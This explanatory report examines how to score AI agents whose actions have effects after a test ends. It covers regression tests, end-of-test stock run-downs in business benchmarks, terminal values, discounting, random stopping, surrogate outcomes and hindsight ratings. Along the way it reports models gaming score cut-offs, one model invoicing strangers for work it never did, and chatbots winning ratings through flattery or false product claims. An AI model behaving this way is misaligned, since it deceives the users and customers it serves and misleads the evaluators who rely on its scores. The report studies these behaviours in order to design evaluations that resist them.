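Estimates by He and colleagues also imply that doubling a program's complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by about 39 per cent, so a rise of 41.6 per cent would reduce them by about 22 per cent. By the same estimates, complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the early gain. The researchers suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Counting lines is also a poor way to measure progress, since a programmer who spends a month simplifying the code may appear to have slowed down.

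### Old tests as an early warning

A *regression test* checks that an existing feature still works after a change. Developers keep the tests from earlier tasks and rerun them after each change, often automatically. These tests are short, but they can catch much of the long-run harm that SWE-Maintain measured.

SlopCodeBench shows how much an evaluator misses by not rerunning earlier tests. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests for the new features at 55 checkpoints, but at 26 of these its program failed at least one test from an earlier checkpoint. Such faults build up if nobody repairs them.

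This strongly supports keeping tests short and checking thoroughly, as long as the checks cover old work as well as new. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents run all earlier tests before they declare a task finished. Their experiment hid those tests from the agents, so it didn't test this advice, and we don't know how many of the failures the agents could have repaired.

Regression tests also cover only what someone has thought to test. In the scheduling program, the agent's change passed every existing test, and the fault appeared only when new code needed the missing names. A reviewer might have noticed that the agent had fixed a few lines instead of the whole file, but automatic tests of earlier features could not have revealed this.

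### A paired test over many more tasks

Repeating SWE-Maintain's comparison over 20 or 50 tasks would show whether clean-looking agent code makes later work harder once it makes up most of a program. Pan and colleagues themselves call for longer sequences to see how long failures persist and whether later agents fix them.

Simply extending the sequences would leave almost no working programs to compare. The best combination of system and model completed all three tasks, with every test passing, in 24 per cent of sequences. At the same rate per task, fewer than one sequence in 10,000 would get through 20 tasks. The researchers would have to let agents see the earlier tests, or repair failures between tasks, so that both versions of the program worked before each comparison. They would also have to define later tasks by what the program does, as SlopCodeBench does, because after 20 tasks the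 two versions might share little of their internal design.

The experiment would also need many pairs. With 619 clean pairs, the interval extended about 3.3 points either side of the estimate, and halving that margin would take about 2,500 pairs. Some of the later tasks should go to human developers, with their working time recorded, because code that slows people down might not lower an agent's success rate. If clean agent code still caused no loss after 50 tasks, regression tests would be enough to protect later work. If the gap widened as the agent's share of the code grew, that would mean a program can make later work harder even when it has no failing tests.

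## How should a score count what happens after the test ends?

A longer test moves the cut-off but doesn't remove it. Even a 500-day test leaves out day 501, and an agent with this information can raise its score in ways that make the uncounted days worse.

Suppose agent B runs a shop that earns 7 a day after spending 20 on new stock, and always holds a week's supply. If the evaluator scores only the cash on day 90, B can stop ordering a week before the end and sell its remaining stock. It saves 140 and finishes with 770 instead of 630, but the shop has nothing to sell on day 91. In a test ten times as long, the same trick would raise B's score by 2 per cent instead of 22, but B would still gain 140 by not ordering in the last week.

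Agents plan for the last day. On day 469 of its best run of CEO-BENCH, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to forecast its cash through the end of the test. The code, which Chen and colleagues reproduce, sets spending on operations at $35,000 for the coming week and cuts it in stages to $7,000 in the final week, although the company still had 7,061 customers.

### Scores at several cut-offs

The simplest remedy is to publish the running total for every day, or at least for several dates, and to report where the agents' totals cross. In the two-shop example, A earns 10 a day for 30 days and 4 a day afterwards, against B's steady 7. On day 45 A is 45 ahead but losing 3 of its lead every day, so anyone with the daily figures can estimate when the lead will run out:

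crossing day = today + current lead / daily fall in the lead = 45 + 45/3 = 60.

Evaluators can therefore work out the right answer from a 45-day test, even though its final total gives the wrong one. They can't do this with a 30-day test because A's lead is still growing on the last day.

If an evaluator compares the curves at enough dates, they will cross somewhere by chance, so it is best to choose the dates before running the test and show the uncertainty around each curve. Cash alone can also mislead near the end. In the last week of the stock trick, B's cash rises faster than ever because B is running down its stock. Plotting stock or customers beside cash would show this.

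### Terminal value

The evaluator can also add a terminal value, V, to the total at the cut-off, G(H), to allow for later income:

score = G(H) + V.

Suppose the evaluator stops both shops on day 30 and adds N further days of income. A's score is 300 + 4N and B's is 210 + 7N, so B comes out ahead when

210 + 7N > 300 + 4N, or N > 30.

This is the same crossing as before, since 30 days of testing plus 30 days of estimated income makes 60. The evaluator doesn't have to run the second month but has to know what each shop will earn in it. The obvious estimate is the income on the last day of the test, which for A is 10 a day. A's score would then be 300 + 10N, and adding a terminal value would increase the wrong agent's lead. If the evaluator partly foresaw the loss of customers and estimated 6 a day, B would score higher only if N exceeded 90. A terminal value corrects a short test only if it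 reflects the state of the business, including how many customers are about to leave.

CEO-BENCH's published figures allow a rough estimate of what a company would earn after the test ends. Claude Fable 5 had $12,587,000 on day 469 and finished with $12,630,000, so its company made about $43,000 in the last month. Another year at that rate would add about $500,000, or 4 per cent of its final cash. This is probably an overestimate, because the model had planned to cut spending in that month. GPT-5.6 Sol finished $1.3 million behind with no customers and would earn nothing more, so the order would stay the same.

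Evaluators who can run the simulation past its last day can estimate V better by having the same fixed program run each business for another few months. A shop with empty shelves and angry customers will earn less under the same management. The program needs no language model, so the extra months take very little compute. The result depends on the program, however. If the program never negotiates, an agent would get no credit for good relations with suppliers.

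A terminal value also gives agents another number to inflate. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue, but Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. An evaluator who counted unpaid invoices as assets would have ranked it first.

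### How SMB Bench closes its books

Bansal and colleagues built their wholesale simulation, SMB Bench, with accounts that make the last-week trick less profitable. The change in business value that they score breaks down as

profit = sales − cost of goods sold − waste − compensation for short deliveries − running costs − reserve for lost customers.

Stock counts as an asset until the business sells it or throws it away, so an agent gains nothing by refusing to replace useful stock to keep cash. The accounts record the cost of each item when it is sold, regardless of when the supplier's bill is due. Some suppliers allow 21 days to pay, so if the score were the cash on the last day, an agent could raise it by buying on credit in the last three weeks, selling the goods and leaving the bills to fall due after the test.

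Counting all leftover stock at cost would create the opposite problem, since an agent could fill the warehouse with lettuce that nobody will buy without lowering its score. The simulator therefore projects demand after the last day and writes off whatever would expire before it could be sold. If 100 kg of lettuce remains, bought at $2 a kilogram, and only 60 kg is projected to sell in time, the simulator writes off the other 40 kg and the business loses $80.

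The reserve for lost customers covers goodwill. If earlier short deliveries have reduced a restaurant's orders, the simulator deducts 30 per cent of the price of the missing orders for the next 28 days. For a restaurant that used to order $100 of produce a day and now orders $40, the deduction is

0.30 × $60 × 28 = $504.

In the quarter when the untrained Qwen3.8-27B kept switching off its customers' cover, the business fell 441 kg short on its deliveries. The closing reserve was $4,177, almost a third of the quarter's $13,913 loss. Counting only the cash on day 90 would have left out this reserve.

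With a 28-day reserve, shop B moves ahead of shop A much sooner. On day 31, A's daily income falls by 6, so the reserve is 6 × 28 = 168, which is more than A's lead of 87. But on day 30 nobody has left yet, so the reserve is zero and A still wins. The reserve covers a loss of customers only after it has begun. It is also too small if customers stay away for longer than 28 days, and an agent that makes its customers more loyal gets no credit for that at the end.

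The two closing adjustments, which Bansal and colleagues write "block quarter-end gaming", remove the largest incentives for it but leave a smaller one. A case of fruit bought for $20 and sold for $30 adds $10 to profit if it sells before the cut-off. If it is still in the warehouse then and can be sold later, it adds nothing, and the agent has already paid for delivery. Ordering fruit on the last morning for the following week therefore slightly reduces the profit counted in the test. When the researchers compared continuations from the same starting points, the agent ordered 100 kg less over the last five days in the more profitable ones than in the others. It may have ordered less because the test was ending, but better forecasting could also explain the difference.

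### The last day in other business tests

Most other business simulations make no such adjustments.

| Test | Score at the end | Left out of the score |
|---|---|---|
| SMB Bench | Change in business value after 90 days | Lost orders after 28 days, any gain in loyalty |
| CEO-BENCH | Cash on day 500 | Customers, reputation, unfinished research |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Bank balance after a year | Unsold stock, reliable suppliers |
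| YC-Bench | Funds after a year | Staff skills, clients' trust |

Andon Labs tells agents in Vending-Bench 2 that it will judge them solely on their bank balance after a year and that "unrealized potential profits" don't count. An item that costs $1 and sells for $2.50 is therefore worth buying only if it has more than a 40 per cent chance of selling before the year ends. Almost any popular product is that likely to sell if the agent orders it early in the year, but very little is in the last few days, because deliveries take time.

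The first Vending-Bench scored net worth, which includes unsold stock. Andon Labs switched to the bank balance to make the goal clearer. This gives agents an exact target and avoids disputes over how to value unsold stock. It also means that running down the stock in December is no evidence of short-sightedness, since the instructions reward it.

### Discounting

Another approach gives up the idea of a single last day and reduces the weight of each later day. With a discount factor of γ, day t has the weight γ^(t−1), and the score of an endless run is

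r(1) + γr(2) + γ²r(3) + …

A constant income of c a day adds up to c / (1 − γ). B's score is therefore 7 / (1 − γ). A earns 10 a day, less 6 a day from day 31, when the weight has fallen to γ^30, so its score is

(10 − 6γ^30) / (1 − γ).

B wins if 7 > 10 − 6γ^30. This simplifies to γ^30 > 0.5, which means income 30 days later must keep more than half its weight. That is true when γ is above 0.5^(1/30), or about 0.977.

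| Discount factor | Weight of day 31 | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 174 | 140 |
| 0.98 | 0.55 | 336 | 350 |
| 0.99 | 0.74 | 556 | 700 |

Choosing a discount factor means choosing how much the future matters, and small changes in a daily factor have large effects. At 0.977 a day, income a year away counts for about one five-thousandth as much as income today. An owner who discounts money at 10 per cent a year has a daily factor of about 0.9997 and would strongly prefer B, while one who thinks the shop has a 5 per cent chance of closing each day should prefer A.

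Discounting makes any finite test more short-sighted, because it reduces the weight of the later days that favour B. In a 90-day test, B wins by 90 without discounting. With discounting, B wins only if γ is above about 0.984, a stricter condition than in an endless run. To get the benefit of the endless sum, an evaluator has to add a terminal value for the days after the cut-off, discounted in the same way.

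### Stopping at random

Nobody can run an endless test, but an evaluator can get the same average score from runs that end. After each day, the evaluator continues the run with probability γ and otherwise stops it. The run always includes day 1, reaches day 2 with probability γ, and reaches day t with probability γ^(t−1). If the score is the plain sum of the rewards received, its expected value is

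r(1) × 1 + r(2) × γ + r(3) × γ² + …,

which is the discounted score. (If the rewards are themselves uncertain, the same result holds for their averages, as long as the stopping doesn't depend on what the agent does.)

Random stopping also removes the known last day. With γ at 0.98, a run lasts 50 days on average, and on any day it reaches, the expected number of days left after that day is 49. The agent therefore never reaches a week in which it should obviously stop buying stock. It still has some reason to prefer early income, because the run may end before the next day, but that reason is no stronger on day 200 than on day 1. None of the four tests in the table above uses random stopping.

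The drawback is that results from individual runs are noisy. At γ = 0.98, B has the higher expected total, 350 against 336, but A is ahead in any run that stops before day 60, as about 70 per cent do. B's advantage comes from a minority of long runs in which it wins by a wide margin. Evaluators therefore have to average the totals, because they would choose A if they counted how often each agent won.

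The average takes many runs to settle. Even if both agents face the same stopping days, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of about 122, while the expected difference is only 14. Just reducing the standard error to 14 would take about 80 pairs of runs. If cost is proportional to run length, 80 runs of the wholesale simulation averaging 50 days would cost about $9,500 for a model like GPT-6 Astra. A higher γ would make B's advantage clearer but would also make the runs longer.

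It takes fewer resources to run every test for a long fixed period and calculate the discounted score from the full record, and the score then doesn't depend on when a run happens to stop. But the agent can anticipate a fixed end. An evaluator could combine the two methods by using random stopping in a few runs to check whether agents behave differently when they don't know the last day. If an agent maintains its stock under random stopping but runs it down before a fixed end, it is responding to the scoring rule and has no general tendency to neglect the future.

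### Putting scores on a scale

Once the cut-off is settled, a profit in dollars is still hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's average of $7,749 in SMB Bench could be excellent or poor, depending on what was possible. As in STOCKTAKE's skill score, two reference policies can serve as fixed points:

scaled score = (agent − fixed rule) / (perfect foresight − fixed rule).

For GPT-6 Astra, the result is

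(7,749 − 6,412) / (16,923 − 6,412) = 1,337 / 10,511 ≈ 0.13.

It closes about 13 per cent of the gap. The scripted expert, with $10,795, closes 42 per cent. GPT-6 Luna's loss of $8,667 gives it a score of −1.43.

The score depends on the choice of fixed points. GPT-6 Astra reaches 46 per cent of perfect foresight when profit is measured from zero instead of from the fixed rule. It closes 31 per cent of the gap when compared with the scripted expert, which knows only what the agent can know. This last figure is the fairest guide to how much a better buyer could have achieved, since no buyer can see the future.

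If the top of a scale is set too high, every agent gets nearly the same score. Chen and colleagues estimate that a perfect run of CEO-BENCH could end with roughly $2.2 billion, which is the most that all 26 customer groups could pay, minus costs and an allowance for friction. On a scale from the starting $1 million to that amount, Claude Fable 5's best run scores 0.5 per cent and the simple program that beat every model scores 0.7 per cent. The estimate shows that agents have plenty of room to improve, but it is too high to be useful for comparing them.

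Scaling also doesn't settle how to average over businesses of different sizes. The six businesses in SMB Bench have potential sales of $91,000 to $340,000 a quarter, so the largest can dominate an average in dollars. Bansal and his co-authors therefore also report profit as a share of sales and compare it with the fixed rule in the same business.

An evaluator can also use a reference policy to measure the end-of-test problem, by running the fixed rule once as usual and once with instructions to stop buying near the end. The difference between the two scores is the amount any agent could gain just by running the business down. A lead smaller than that is weak evidence that the leading agent is better.

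### Bankruptcies and best runs

If a run breaks down before the end, evaluators have to choose its score, and that choice can determine the ranking. When Bansal and his colleagues compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after training on their development business, each version attempted 12 quarters. The trained version completed them all, but the untrained one failed once, on day 75, and they scored that quarter at −$25,000.

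| Score given to the failed quarter | Average before training | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| −$10,000 | $2,466 | $2,419 |
| −$25,000 (used) | $1,216 | $2,419 |
| −$65,000 | −$2,117 | $2,419 |

The trained version leads only if the penalty is harsher than about $10,600. If the failed quarter is left out and the three versions of the business count equally, the untrained version leads with $3,279. The penalty in the last row is roughly the one the researchers used when training on dollar profits. The standard error of the difference was about $2,560, so the data don't support a firm ranking under any of these rules.

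A score floor that is too lenient can reward bad gambles. In CEO-BENCH, a bankrupt company ends with zero, however much it would have owed. Suppose an agent has $50,000 left and can take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of winning $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of losing $200,000. The gamble loses $80,000 on average if debts count, but if the lowest possible score is zero, it raises the agent's expected final score from $50,000 to $105,000.

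Reporting only the best run further encourages gambling. For scores that follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A steady agent that averages $5,000 with a standard deviation of $500 has an expected best run of about $5,400. An erratic agent that averages $4,000 with a standard deviation of $3,000 has an expected best run of about $6,500, so it ranks higher despite its lower average. The erratic agent's advantage grows with the number of attempts, so best runs from tests with different numbers of attempts aren't comparable.

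The headline figures for CEO-BENCH come from the best runs, but Chen and colleagues also publish every run, so readers can correct for this. Andon Labs lets readers switch from the ordinary average of its five runs to the *geometric mean*, which is the fifth root of the five balances multiplied together. If four runs end with $10,000 and one with $100, the ordinary average is $8,020 and the geometric mean is about $3,980. One very bad run lowers the geometric mean sharply, and one run that ends with nothing makes it zero. An owner who can afford only one shop may prefer this measure, but an owner with a hundred shops would care more about the ordinary average. Reporting the share of bankruptcies separately from the average of the completed runs lets each owner decide how much weight to give bankruptcy.

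### Fifteen businesses with real money

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, raises all these questions. AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came up with their own business ideas and tried to make a profit from real customers. Each company's models had five businesses, and all 15 had lost money at the first count.

| Models from | Sales | Average loss | Range of losses |
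|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Anthropic | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Google | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

OpenAI's businesses rank first by money, though they had sold nothing. An agent that did nothing would have lost nothing and beaten all 15. Any test of new businesses should include this do-nothing agent as a baseline, because most businesses spend money before they earn any, and a very short test rewards whichever agent spends least. In the 72-hour test by Bottleneck Labs, where revenue was zero throughout, one model slept for more than 40 hours in a row, which would tend to limit its losses.

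The window in Andon Labs' test was apparently 77 hours. That figure and the starting sum of $1,000 come from SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a pair of machine-written summaries. The claim in one summary that only Anthropic's model made sales is wrong, because Andon Labs lists a sale for a Google business. The 77-hour figure therefore needs confirmation from Andon Labs.

The ranking is uncertain even for the first few days, because it is based on only five businesses per company. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is $113 per business, about 1.3 times its standard error. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, accounts for half of Anthropic's total loss.

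Anthropic's businesses could overtake OpenAI's later, but the first count doesn't show that they will. SnipVote puts their revenue at $698, or about $63 for each of their 11 sales. Their revenue and losses add up to total costs of about $1,711, or $156 a sale. If most of that went on setting up, such as building a website, nine more sales at no extra cost would close the $566 gap with OpenAI's businesses. If most of it went on advertising, and each new customer costs as much to attract as the first 11 did, every further sale would lose about $92 and the gap would widen.

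Santa Picked Up, which made four of Anthropic's 11 sales, will also presumably have few customers after Christmas. A second count in late January, with setup costs and advertising listed separately, would show which of the other businesses could keep their customers without losing money on them.

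## Can an early measurement stand in for a late outcome?

Andon Labs can wait until January to see which of its 15 businesses last. But a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot often has to decide within weeks, long before anyone knows which version keeps its users or leaves them better off. The developer may look for a *surrogate*, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. Cancer researchers do this when they judge a drug by tumour size, because survival takes years to observe. A shop owner might use the number of complaints in the first week to predict how many customers will have left by the third month.

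An early measurement can predict an outcome well and still be a bad surrogate for it. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. It randomised patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug, so the treatment looked successful on the early measurement. By the final report in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5 per cent). The drugs apparently caused fatal rhythm disturbances that the count of extra beats did not predict.

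### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined what a surrogate has to do. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, he required that a test for an effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. This works if the surrogate captures everything about the treatment that matters for the outcome. With W for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the late outcome, the main condition is

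P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Prentice's condition is that once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment someone received doesn't help us predict the outcome. Prentice wrote it for the rate at which patients die or relapse over time, but the idea is the same. Extra heartbeats didn't meet this condition for the heart drugs, because among patients with equally few extra beats, those taking the drug were more likely to die.

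Medical researchers often turn the criterion into four checks. The treatment must improve the outcome, it must improve the surrogate, the surrogate and the outcome must be correlated, and the treatment's effect on the outcome must become statistically insignificant after adjusting for the surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies these checks to relapses in the first year of multiple sclerosis treatment. A small trial can pass the fourth check simply because it has too few patients to detect the remaining effect.

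The criterion is hard to meet strictly, because one early measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* considers it sound but impractical for most clinical trials.

### The surrogate index

Several early measurements together may capture more than one alone. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines them into a single prediction of the late outcome. The method needs past data on early measurements and late outcomes, which don't have to record who received which treatment. It also needs data on treatments and early measurements from a new experiment, whose late outcomes haven't happened yet.

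Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new chatbot will keep more of its users for six months, but the only early measurement is whether each user gave a thumbs-up in the first week.

1. Learn from the past data how the early measurement predicts the late outcome. Past users who gave a thumbs-up stayed 60 per cent of the time, and the others stayed 40 per cent of the time.
2. Assign new users at random to the old or the new model. Give each one a predicted chance of staying, 0.60 or 0.40, according to their rating.
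3. Compare the average predictions. With the old model, 50 per cent of users give a thumbs-up, so the average is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50. With the new one, 70 per cent do, so it is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.54.

The index predicts that the new model will raise retention by 4 percentage points. With several early measurements, step 1 becomes a regression. The simplest version multiplies the change in each measurement by its coefficient and adds up the results.

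The prediction equals the true average effect if three assumptions hold. Below, ⊥ means "is independent of", | means "given", X is what is known about people beforehand, and P indicates which of the two data sets a person belongs to. Y(0) and Y(1) are the outcomes a person would have without and with the treatment, and S(0) and S(1) are the corresponding values of S.

| Assumption | In symbols | In the chatbot example |
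|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1) \| X, within the experiment | Chance decides who gets the new model |
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y \| S, X, within the experiment | Among similar users with the same rating, those with the new model stay as often as those with the old one |
| Comparability | P ⊥ Y \| S, X | A thumbs-up predicts staying as well for the new users as it did for past ones |

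Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. Researchers have to justify the other two from knowledge of the subject, because the two data sets can't be used to test them. Testing them requires data on the treatment, early measurements and late outcome for the same people.

### A job programme with a known result

Athey and colleagues had such records for a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, the programme had randomly assigned 4,405 people to receive help and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the help raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The researchers set the late Riverside results aside and tried to predict them from the early ones. They used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to estimate how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted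 later employment.

| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect, seven and a half years early. Assuming that the effect so far would last gave almost twice the right answer, because the programme's effect was largest at the beginning and then faded. With only one quarter of data, the index was too low, because some of the programme's benefits didn't yet show in people's first three months of work.

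The researchers used the full records to test the assumptions. With one quarter of data, people who had received help were still 5.2 percentage points more likely to be in work later than similar people with the same early record, so surrogacy failed. With six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. But comparability failed at six quarters, because people in Riverside were about 1.1 points less likely to be in work than people elsewhere with the same record and background.

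The index probably still worked despite this failure because a constant error in its predictions cancels out when the groups are compared. If the past data make the prediction 1.1 points too high for everyone in Riverside, the difference between the groups with and without help is unaffected, but an error that varied with the early record would not cancel.

The accuracy depended heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The researchers could also see the actual long-run effect when they judged that six quarters were enough, so the result is a demonstration on one programme rather than a forecast. They propose building a library of indices that have matched known long-run results, for use on similar programmes. Users would have to judge whether a programme is similar enough. A post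 on the World Bank's Development Impact blog gives the example of someone who measures a training programme's early effects in Guatemala but has to use Mexican records to estimate how early employment predicts later employment.

### When the index gets the direction wrong

Now suppose the new chatbot earns its extra thumbs-up by flattering people. Some users enjoy the flattery but get worse advice and eventually leave, so retention is 8 points lower at any given rating. Users who gave a thumbs-up stay 52 per cent of the time, and the others stay 32 per cent of the time. True retention is

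0.7 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.46.

The index predicts that retention will rise from 50 to 54 per cent, but retention falls to 46 per cent. Surrogacy fails because the new model affects retention in a way that the rating doesn't capture. Comparability also fails, because the past users had never used the flattering model. Any drop in retention of more than 4 points at a given rating would turn the predicted rise into a fall.

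More data would narrow the interval around the index's estimate without correcting the error. With 10,000 users per group, and treating the past retention rates as exact, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3.7 to 4.3 points. Measuring retention directly after six months would give an interval about five times as wide, but around the right answer. The index is more precise because it leaves out all the variation in retention that ratings don't predict, including the part the flattery causes.

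The index can also mislead when the new model has no hidden harm. People with plenty of free time may rate more answers and stay longer. If free time explained the whole difference between 60 and 40 per cent, persuading more people to click would not retain any more users. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices (2024)* warns that such hidden factors can produce the *surrogate paradox*, in which a change raises early engagement but lowers later retention.

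More early measurements can help if they capture different effects. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises clicks without raising interest in the product, so an index that also includes time spent on the seller's website will be less biased. For the chatbot, suppose past data give a weight of 0.10 to a thumbs-up and 0.40 to a second visit within a week. If the flattering model raises thumbs-up by 20 points but lowers second visits by 15, the index predicts a change of

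0.10 × 20 − 0.40 × 15 = −4 points,

which is correct. This works only because the harm already shows in the second visits.

### What companies see when tests run longer

Large websites have the most experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that a change seldom helps in the short run but harms in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

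The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is the same outcome measured early, such as the effect on visits in the first week. They mostly asked whether the early and late results would lead to the same decision. The Riverside result meets that standard because both effects were positive, even though the early one was nearly double the true one. An elaborate index is more useful when the size of the effect matters, as when a programme is expensive. It can also help decide who should receive a treatment. *Targeting for long-term outcomes (2020)* found that choosing customers by their early revenue did not detectably improve on existing practice, while an index built from the first month or more of data gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

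Exceptions to the experts' rule are rare, but they are important for chatbots. Reversals were more common when a company changed the quality of what people see, changed a game to get more money from its players, or changed prices.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality signals from some users' feeds | Activity higher after one month | Activity lower after two years |
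| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |

Flattery also changes the quality of what people see, so it resembles these cases more than it resembles a typical website change. A two-month test might have missed the Facebook reversal too. Even if 95 per cent agreement held everywhere, a platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year would make about 500 decisions that a longer test would change.

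The favourable evidence is also selective. Companies stop experiments that are obviously going badly, so they have fewer long records of harmful changes than of helpful ones. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that little of the evidence on reversals is both systematic and public.

A surrogate can stop predicting the late outcome once it is used as a target. One participant described a company that finds that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but the people who came back because of a notification may be no more likely to be active on day 60. The workshop's main recommendation was therefore to run at least a few long experiments, even if only to check whether the surrogate still predicts the outcome.

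### Users who learn to ignore advertisements

Google did this for ads on its search page. Showing more ads can raise revenue immediately, but if the ads are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) set out to measure this learning, which they call ads blindness.

To isolate the effect of learning, the researchers showed one group more advertisements than the other for months, then gave both groups the same page. Any difference in clicking during this *post-period* had to come from what people had learned earlier. During the earlier months, a difference could also have come from the pages themselves.

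A post-period gives no result until the long test is over. To track learning during the test, the researchers also picked a new group each day from people who normally saw the ordinary page, and showed them the extra advertisements for that day only. The long-term group and the one-day group saw the same page that day, so the difference between them showed how much the long-term group had learned so far.

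In Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, a shorter account of the work, the authors report that the learning followed curves that rise quickly and then level off. Such a curve has the form

L(t) = L × (1 − 2^(−t/h)),

where L is the final effect and h is the time it takes to reach half of it. Sigerson and colleagues put h at around a month for the effect of content ranking on daily visits to social media. At that rate, a one-week test sees about 15 per cent of the final effect, a two-week test 28 per cent, and a three-month test 88 per cent.

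Suppose a website shows 10 per cent more advertisements, and its users eventually become 12 per cent less likely to click on each one. With the same one-month half-life, the number of clicks is still about 6 per cent higher after two weeks, so a company that ended its test then would keep the extra advertisements. But clicks eventually fall to about 3 per cent below their original level, since 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968.

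Once they had measured the learning, Hohnhold and colleagues built a model to predict it from early measurements of the advertisements' relevance and of the pages they led to. Google changed how it ranks advertisements to account for the long-run effect, and over two years it cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half. The researchers say this was good for both users and the business, though they give no revenue figures. Each data point for the model took about three months to collect, so they had few. They also found the effects of changes to page layout much harder to predict than the effects of changes to the advertisements.

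An evaluator could use the same design for chatbots by giving two groups different chatbots for a month and then giving both the same one. Any remaining difference in loneliness, or in how readily people trust an answer, would be a change in the users and not just a reaction to the chatbot they are using.

### Rating the advice after seeing the result

When the early measurement is a person's opinion, evaluators can show that person a simulated result before asking for a rating. Liang and colleagues did this in their shopping experiment and call the method *hindsight simulation*.

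A rating given straight after a conversation is partly a prediction. A shopper who has just chosen a television with a chatbot's help rates the advice by how good they expect the television to be, and much of that expectation comes from what the chatbot said. The chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by finding a better television or by making a bad one sound better.

Liang and colleagues express the difference with two quantities. In simplified form,

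foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × U(s, z).

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the benefit the user can expect from the choices they then make. The foresight value weights the possible states by the user's beliefs, b, which the chatbot has influenced. The hindsight value weights them by the simulator's beliefs, P, which are based on information w, which excludes the conversation.

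Suppose a suitable television is worth +1 to the user, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. The chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K, and the user becomes 95 per cent sure of it and buys. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A simulator that gives the television a 10 per cent chance of having 8K puts the hindsight value at 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. If the chatbot had told the truth, the user would have bought nothing, for a value of 0. Foresight therefore rewards the lie and hindsight rewards the truth. (Some researchers nevertheless want to train on an overseer's foresight, as a protection against misconduct.)

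Hindsight has a cut-off as well. If the simulation covers N steps after the conversation, later benefits have a discount factor of γ, and rewards range over an interval of width R, the comparison between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, this is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The formula covers only what happens after the simulation stops and assumes the simulated steps are right.

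### Shops, restaurants and courses

The researchers also tested the method on advice about restaurants and online courses. They trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons per setting. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user and simulated the outcomes. These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B with the researchers' main training method.

| What the chatbot trained on | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True benefit to the user |
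|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Rating after an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Rating after an outcome simulated by Llama-2-7B itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The first chatbot got nearly perfect ratings, yet at least 71 per cent of its users must have bought something unsuitable, because only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true benefit for restaurants and courses, and training with hindsight reversed the fall in benefit. Training on shopping alone also affected Llama-3-8B's average score on a set of tests for made-up facts, which rose from 0.44 before training to 0.50 with hindsight and was 0.43 with immediate ratings.

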